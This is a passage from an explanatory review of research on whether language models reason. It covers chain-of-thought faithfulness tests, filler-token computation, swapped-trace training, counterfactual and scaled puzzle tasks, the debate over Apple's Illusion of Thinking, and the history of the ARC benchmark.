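Other tasks showed much less dependence. The last two columns of the table show how often the tampering changed the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues intervened.

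| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Dependence when cut short | Dependence when corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the school science questions, the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote any steps. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

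Lanham and colleagues then varied the difficulty directly by having models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Models depended on their written steps more when there were more numbers to add, and larger models depended on them less than smaller ones did. The claim that a model does not need the steps may therefore hold for one model or problem and not for another. For example, a small model may have to write out a sum that a large model can do without writing anything.

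### Dots instead of words

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of thought with dots and, like Wei and colleagues, found no gain in accuracy. This seemed to rule out the idea that extra tokens help simply by letting the model do more computation.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots that it produces before answering. They trained a small model to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The numbers 12, 45 and 53 qualify, since 1 + 4 + 5 and 2 + 5 + 3 both end in 0. On longer lists, the model failed when it had to answer immediately but reached 100% accuracy when it could produce dots first. Each dot gives the network another place to compute. For instance, it can add a pair of numbers at one dot, and a later layer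 can check whether a third number completes the set.

The model learned to use dots only when its training mixed them with written chains that split the problem into independent pair sums. It did not learn to use them from chains in which each step built on the one before. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

By 2026 some large models did benefit from filler text, without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or similar filler between question and answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller when the models had to recall two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. DeepSeek V3 went from 21% to 24%. A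 third large model, Qwen 3, gained nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also used a second language model to help interpret the network's internal state at the dots, and recovered the intermediate values of the calculation in 82% to 94% of cases. They then copied the state at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the second system's answer about 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the first system's answer. Most of the changed answers were correct for neither system, so the transfer was imperfect, but the answer did depend on what the network had computed at the dots. When the model got a two-fact question wrong, its internal state usually contained both facts but not their sum.

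These results show that a model can solve some multi-step problems without writing readable steps. They count against the third conclusion, because the model combined intermediate values that appeared nowhere in its output. In the equations task, it had to compute those values from numbers in the question and could not recall them as facts.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the steps in a model's training data with irrelevant ones. The prose of a model such as R1 is too loose for a program to check line by line, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch on mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is the horizontal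 plus vertical distance to the goal. Its record of the cells it creates and closes is called a trace.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and solutions. A second was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze. A third was trained on solutions without traces.

| Training data | Mazes solved, same type as in training | Mazes solved, cave-like type not in training |
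|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped, incorrect traces never wrote a valid trace when it reached a correct solution, yet it did slightly better than the model trained on correct traces. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the swapped-trace model solved 89.1% of mazes of the training type, while the correct-trace model solved 56.2%. Mixing correct and swapped traces in the training data gave worse results than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to suggest that the traces need to be consistent rather than correct.

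Valmeekam and colleagues also checked the traces of models trained on correct traces. On the first type of maze, 97.7% of correct solutions came with a valid trace. That is a close link, so the researchers set too strict a standard when they treat anything short of 100% as evidence that valid traces and correct solutions do not reliably occur together. Their other results are stronger evidence for that claim. When they gave a similar model mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning raised the cave-trained model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

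The swapped traces show that steps can help a model even when their apparent meaning is unrelated to the problem. The model still found correct paths through most of the new mazes it was given, so the result doesn't show that it did nothing to solve them. It may have used the trace the way Pfau's model used dots, to carry out a computation that the text doesn't describe. The main models had only about 380 million parameters, though Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning one with 8 billion.

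### Measuring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimated how much each step contributes to the answer in large reasoning models. They change the numbers in a step s slightly to get an altered step s′, stop the chain there and measure the probability that the model gives to its original final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to see whether it is sufficient by itself. The score is the average size of the two effects:

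TTS(s) = ½ × ( |P(s) − P(s′)| with earlier steps intact + |P(s) − P(s′)| with earlier steps altered )

If changing a step lowers the probability of the final answer from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the step's score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps reduced its accuracy only slightly, while deleting high-scoring steps reduced it quickly.

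These deletions are made with hindsight. A person who tries three routes to a proof and succeeds with the third can cut the first two from the write-up, but might not have found the third without them. Zhao and colleagues partly answered this objection by training a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its average output on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88%, so at least some of the text was unnecessary. The remaining steps affected the answer, though often only a little.

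*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to 16 frontier models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4. It tests whether steps are necessary and whether they are sufficient. Like Young, it finds that training method matters more than size.

### Why hard problems need the steps

Theory explains why a model can skip its steps on some problems but not on others. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the problem is, which limits the computation in each run. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Most theorists believe this class excludes some simple-sounding tasks, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles.

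How far written steps lift this limit depends on how many the model may write for an input of length n:

- a number that grows like log n adds little;
- a number proportional to n is enough to track the cups, or to simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states;
- a number that grows as a power of n lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

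Dots don't have the same effect, because the network can process them all in parallel and no dot passes on a result that a later run could build on. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with any polynomial number of dots remains inside TC⁰. Dots may help with problems that split into independent parts, like the ones they tested, but not with long sequences in which each operation needs the previous result.

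These theorems concern idealised transformers and show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The limits on models that don't write steps also depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. Still, the theorems are consistent with experiments. Wei and colleagues found that writing steps helped most on the hardest problems, and Lanham and colleagues found that models depended most on their steps in the longest sums.

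The theory also allows a model to need its steps even if they are a poor explanation. The intermediate result has to carry over from one run to the next, but the English around it may have no effect. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a model's steps had little effect on its accuracy. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as the stored state of a computation rather than as text to be read for its English meaning.

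### Approximate retrieval or human-like reasoning?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call on researchers to stop treating these intermediate tokens as thoughts. They argue that the habit creates false trust, and cite their own experiment in which people who saw a model's chain, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept wrong answers. They suggest that the tokens work as additions to the prompt. For a task T, some added text PA makes a correct solution more likely:

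P(correct answer given T + PA) > P(correct answer given T)

This does not require PA to make sense to a person. The position paper addresses only whether the steps lead logically to the solution, not whether models reason as people do.

In July 2026 Kambhampati described a broader hypothesis, "approximate retrieval", to Quanta Magazine. He places what reasoning models do between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the model has learned an enormous number of worked solutions, and its intermediate tokens make it more likely to produce and combine suitable pieces of them. He compared this to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

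Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took the opposite view in the same article. He said of the company's proof of the unit distance problem that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read the chain of thought. OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Bubeck dismissed Apple's critical paper "The Illusion of Thinking" as wrong, blaming its findings on a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He also thought it more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it.

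Bubeck's evidence does not establish the human-like process he describes, because a model that worked in some other way could also write a readable chain of thought. A rewritten summary is even weaker evidence. The proof does show that the model can reach a correct new result, and mathematicians can check that result without trusting the chain of thought.

Kambhampati's hypothesis fits the results on swapped traces and decorative steps, but other results suggest that models do more than retrieve. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise wrong answers to particular questions, and separately inserted misleading cues into their chains of thought. Both interventions changed the models' answers, so both memory and the written chain influenced them. Both changed answers less often in mathematics and logic, in larger models, and in models trained by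 reinforcement learning rather than on another model's outputs. Wang and colleagues take this resistance as a sign of reasoning, though a model that had firmly memorised the right answer would also resist. The values that Brauer and colleagues found at the dots are harder to explain as recall.

The term "approximate retrieval" is also loose enough to cover a good deal of computation, since combining old pieces in a new order can be a form of reasoning. The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts where models will fail. The natural prediction is that accuracy will drop as problems become less similar to the examples in the training data, even when the same method solves them.

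## What do altered and scaled-up problems show?

Researchers have two main ways to test whether accuracy drops on less familiar problems. They change details of a familiar problem, such as its number base or alphabet, or they keep a puzzle's rules but make it longer. Accuracy has usually fallen in both kinds of test, sometimes to zero, and most of the argument since 2023 has been about why.

### Adding in base nine

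In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, gives 0 and carries 1, and so does the next, 2 + 6 + 1, so the answer is 100. (Converted to base ten, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) Someone who understands column addition has to change only the point at which they carry. A model that has only memorised base-ten sums will tend to answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base nine.

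Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks on this plan and called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. They write a task as a function f_w, where w is the set of conditions, or "world", in which someone performs it. The experimenter keeps the task f, changes w and compares the scores:

drop = accuracy under the usual w − accuracy under the altered w

If the original and altered versions of a task are equally hard, a model using a general procedure should score about the same on both, while a model whose procedure depends on the usual conditions should score much lower on the altered version. The altered tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a guitar with one or two strings retuned.

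GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did substantially worse on nearly all the altered versions, though they still beat chance on most tasks. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from almost perfect to almost zero. A model could have failed by ignoring the instruction to use base nine, so Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which whole number follows 18 in that base (20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main tasks.

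The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorised answers. Memorisation seems doubtful for four-digit sums, because there are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A procedure that GPT-4 had practised mainly in base ten would produce the same pattern.

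In "Reasoning or Reciting?", models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. "Reasoning or Reciting?" describes reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. It also acknowledges that it could not make the two versions of each task equally hard. Base-eleven addition has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. These differences could exaggerate the drop in performance on the altered tasks. The training data may also have contained some of the altered conditions, which would make the measured drop too small.

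These scores are from early 2023 models. Models that can solve most of FrontierMath would very likely do well on two-digit addition in base nine, but this is inferred from their performance on harder mathematics, not from rerunning the test.

### Shuffled alphabets, ciphers and kiwis

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way, usually to i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on problems like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded by testing people and GPT models on versions that shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply.

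Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered task also required counting. A model has seen the ordinary alphabet so often that it can produce the next letter without searching. With a shuffled alphabet, it has to find a letter in the list and count from there, and language models of that period counted badly. When Webb's group let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could often identify the analogy. But people handled both the analogy and the counting without a computer, so Lewis and Mitchell's finding still holds for the model without code.

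Thomas McCoy, who had also led the work on HANS, varied the probability of the answer instead of changing the rules. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps whether or not the message makes sense. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely English text and 13% when it was unlikely. When McCoy and his co-authors tested o1 in 2024, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. Training for reasoning had made the model much better at ciphers, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

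*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, returned to the school word problems of GSM8K. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that chance could account for much of this. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

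√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 percentage points

and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 13 points. The critics also found that the average drop was not statistically significant for most of the models taken singly, and that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

Their objections barely apply to a second experiment in the same paper, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models, including o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by as much as 65 points in the worst case and by about 17 for o1-preview, far more than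 chance would produce. Pupils who have learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake, but Apple's researchers did not test any.

### When people would slip too

People often do worse on altered problems even when they have a general procedure for solving them. For instance, they judge the logic of an argument less reliably when its content conflicts with what they believe, which psychologists call the content effect. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) lists this effect among the human-like biases that others have reported in language models. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the models they tested judged conclusions more accurately when more of the premises were true in the real world. It would be odd to conclude from this pattern alone that the models don't reason, since the same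 argument would apply to people.

A large drop in accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence against reasoning than a small one. In an invented example, an observer starts out 50% confident that a system reasons, then sees its accuracy drop by ten points. If 60% of reasoners and 90% of shortcut-users would show that drop, the likelihood ratio is 0.67 and the observer's confidence falls to 40%. If accuracy instead falls to zero, which 2% of reasoners and 50% of shortcut-users would show, the ratio is 0.04 and confidence falls to about 4%.

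Few of these experiments tested people. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but could manage them with enough time to think and revise. Lewis and Mitchell's test is more informative than most because it included people, who coped with the same alteration.

Some wrong answers may come from imitating text that contains errors, rather than from failed attempts to answer correctly. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, continues a document in whatever way is likely. Chan and colleagues point out that textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, so a base model may answer a question with a wrong option followed by an explanation of why it is wrong. They argue that failures in base models need not carry over to models trained to answer correctly. Their argument applies to GPT-J, a base model whose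 accuracy depended strongly on how common a number was.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time. The researchers had found mathematics benchmarks hard to interpret because models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data.

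| Puzzle | Task at size n | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in proportion to n | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
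| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to n | About 30 blocks |

The main comparison was between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and V3. The tests also included a smaller DeepSeek model and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, with up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and the DeepSeek models. A simulator checked the moves in order and recorded the first illegal one. A solution counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but it did not have to be the shortest.

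On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero, however much computation they had. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less before answering, although most had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

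Shojaee and colleagues examined where Claude went wrong. On small puzzles, it often found a correct solution early in its working, then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the correct solution late, and on the largest, it never found one. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fail in fewer than 50 with 12. It could solve the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but in River Crossing with three pairs it typically broke a rule by about the fourth move.

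The finding in "The Illusion of Thinking" that drew the most attention came from putting the solution algorithm in the prompt. The paper argues that following an algorithm should take much less work than discovering one. But in both puzzles tested this way, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

### Which objections hold up

The paper drew replies within days. The best known, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

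Lawsen first objected that the models ran out of tokens. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the final list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, against a limit of 64,000. The limit explains failures at 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed everything above 12. It can't explain failures at 8 disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen, who revised an earlier calculation on this point, accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop, and quotes one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

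A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first error in the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi typically came about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. Stopping early does not explain a wrong move at that point, though whatever leads a model to cut a long answer short might also make it more error-prone before it stops.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Even with these short outputs, the model still failed at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory, they began to struggle at 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. The method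 may have made the puzzle harder, since a model that sees only the current position has to work out its plan again.

A related objection resembles the one that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had made to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each move right with probability q, its chance of solving an n-disk puzzle is

accuracy = q^(2ⁿ − 1)

With q at 99%, the model would solve 73% of 5-disk puzzles, 28% of 7-disk puzzles, 8% of 8-disk puzzles and almost none with 10 disks. A constant 1% error rate per move would therefore look like a collapse. Shojaee and colleagues responded by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token rather than picking at random. It then collapsed at 8 disks rather than 9. This shows that random choice was not the cause, but a model also makes errors when its most probable token is wrong, so the objection still applies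 to Hanoi. It does not explain River Crossing, where a model with a 1% error rate per move would solve the 11-move puzzle about 90% of the time.

River Crossing had a more serious fault. Lawsen correctly pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero for failing to do something impossible. Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

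Even that smaller result did not hold for another model from the same year. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for two and three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

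The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because the same moves repeat. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, for 197 crossings in all, without separating an actor from their agent. A model still has to find that pattern and keep to it. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models fail at River Crossing because large examples are scarce on the web, but examples with 100 pairs must be even scarcer. Gemini's results fit better with the view that a puzzle's difficulty depends more on how much search it needs than on how many moves it takes.

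Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, although the simulator accepted any solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, and the prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer asks for it. This requirement may explain some failures on that puzzle, but the objection does not apply to the other three.

Other critics said that people would fail too. None of these three papers tested people on the puzzles, so the models' scores can't be compared with human ones. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 written moves, which is a good reason not to infer from the collapse that a model doesn't understand the puzzle. The comparison with people is a weaker defence of the models' reliability, since the models had tens of thousands of tokens in which to keep track of the disks. Tal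 Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory had published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not one calls that reasoning.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether models fail because they don't know a procedure or because they can't execute it. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high and they used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The same Claude model could not reliably write out the moves for 8 disks.

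The programs show that the models could state the general procedure. They are weaker evidence that the models could have worked it out, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student using software in an integration exam. The comparison is fair if the exam tests calculation by hand. But they also claim that the models lack generalisable reasoning, and a correct program for any number of disks is about as general as a solution can be.

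This also makes the experiment with the supplied algorithm less surprising. If the models had already learned how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, giving them the algorithm would add nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a search with backtracking, which tries each possible move and goes back if it leads nowhere. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching. The result shows that the models executed long procedures badly, as Shojaee and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that they failed when they only had to follow a fixed list of steps.

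*LEAD* (2026) uses a cleaner version of the test. It supplies the optimal strategy for both puzzles and compares ways of carrying it out. In one, the model works through the whole puzzle in a single context. In another, it sees only the current position and gives the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* attributes many failures on long problems to execution rather than planning.

Models can also fail at planning. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-5-Thinking on a sliding-tile puzzle, without code or other tools. When a checking program listed the legal moves at every turn, the models solved none of the puzzles. The list kept them from breaking the rules, so they failed because they didn't choose moves that brought them closer to the goal.

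A model that can write a program to produce the moves, but cannot write out the moves itself, has a general procedure that it can pass to a computer. It cannot reliably carry out that procedure on its own. Critics who want it to do so are asking for something that many people also cannot do for long calculations, and engineers who can give the model a computer may not need that ability.

### After GPT-5.5

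Apple's results are for models from early 2025. In July 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. He gave no data, and no one appears to have published a direct retest of GPT-5.5 or a later model on the four puzzles.

The closest published tests used slightly older models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini, the small version of GPT-5, solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size on its own, and 91% inside a system of cooperating agents. It disputes the claim that language models can't solve large Hanoi puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine scalable puzzles. It still reports a sharp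 collapse on Hanoi, once small errors compound and the solution becomes too long for the model to track.

These results are compatible if newer models fail at larger sizes, as Subbarao Kambhampati believes. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models seem to have extended it unevenly. Bubeck's statement is stronger because it implies that the failure no longer occurs. Running a current model without tools on puzzles well beyond 8 disks would help distinguish the two views by showing whether its accuracy eventually falls.

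Success would also be weaker evidence now than in June 2025, because Apple has published its prompts and developers could have trained models on these puzzles. A new puzzle with an equally simple rule and an equally long solution would better test whether the newer models can carry out long procedures in general.

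## Did puzzles built to be unfamiliar settle the question?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. To measure how efficiently a system learns something new, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that no system was supposed to have practised. AI systems did badly on ARC for five years. Between December 2024 and September 2026, they reached high scores on it and on two harder successors.

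### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The average runs over a chosen scope, the set of tasks that count, and weights each task by its importance. The other terms are:

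- generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that a system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that works in practice;
- priors, the share of the solution already built into the system;
- experience, the relevant new information the system receives during practice.

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of computer programs. If the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and a system still needs 400 bits after using its starting knowledge and the practice solution, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on this task, both with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8. Leaving skill aside, each system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience, which is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the quick learner and 0.4 /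 1.0 = 0.4 for the slow one. By this measure the slow learner is half as intelligent, although both would score the same on a test of skill.

No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, so nobody can compute these numbers exactly. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests. It also explains why Chollet thought playing chess well shows intelligence in a person, who had to learn the game with general abilities, but not in a program written for chess.

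### How ARC works

ARC has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Each puzzle shows about three input grids with their output grids, then a new input grid. The solver gets three attempts to construct the new output exactly, including its size. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours.

Following the formula, the puzzles limit experience by giving only a few examples each, and control priors by using only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet and his helpers made most of the puzzles by hand, each with its own rule, so that developers couldn't generate endless practice material or write the solutions into their programs.

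*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses the example of a simple ARC puzzle whose three-by-three grids have one grey cell in each row. The version below has the same kind of rule, with invented colours and positions.

| | Grey cell in input rows 1, 2, 3 | Colour of output rows 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| Example 2 | middle, left, middle | yellow, red, yellow |
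| Test | left, right, middle | ? |

In the examples, the colour of each output row matches the position of its grey cell. A grey cell in the middle goes with yellow all three times, one on the left goes with red both times, and the only one on the right goes with green. Example 1 alone would also fit a fixed order of green, yellow and red from top to bottom, but example 2 rules that out because its top row is yellow. If each row takes its colour from the position of its grey cell, the answer is red, green, yellow.

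Other rules also fit. One is to divide a row of any width into three regions and colour the row according to which region contains the odd cell. On a three-by-three grid this gives the same answer, so a correct output doesn't show which rule the solver used.

Chollet himself acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalisation each puzzle required, or shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. He also warned that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. He suggested that an interactive test that counted how much feedback a solver needed would measure intelligence more directly.

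### From 5% to 87.5%

The winner of the first public ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the program searched combinations of hand-written grid operations. Large language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o only 5% by 2024. That year, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the benchmark and its contests. Chollet argued that language models scored poorly because they store millions of small programs and fetch one that suits the prompt, but can't combine them into a new program for a new problem.

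On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which reported results for a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. On 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 172 times as much computation. According to ARC Prize's revised estimate of December 2025, the two runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

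Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He thought o3 was searching through possible chains of thought and, in effect, writing a new program for each puzzle, though he noted that outsiders could only speculate about how it worked. He also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It still failed some very easy puzzles.

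The expense doesn't refute Chollet's reading, because simple enumeration of programs had reached at most about 50% over the years, and o3 beat that with six samples. A bigger problem is that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC's rules allow this, and the test puzzles were different, but Chollet's formula divides by experience, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much ARC-like material o3 had seen. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

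Vakde's later *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation set. A score near 44% therefore doesn't require a model with broad abilities, though 87.5% is much higher.

### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on lookalikes

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. The previous December, Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, which was not the one ARC Prize had tested, scored 41% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

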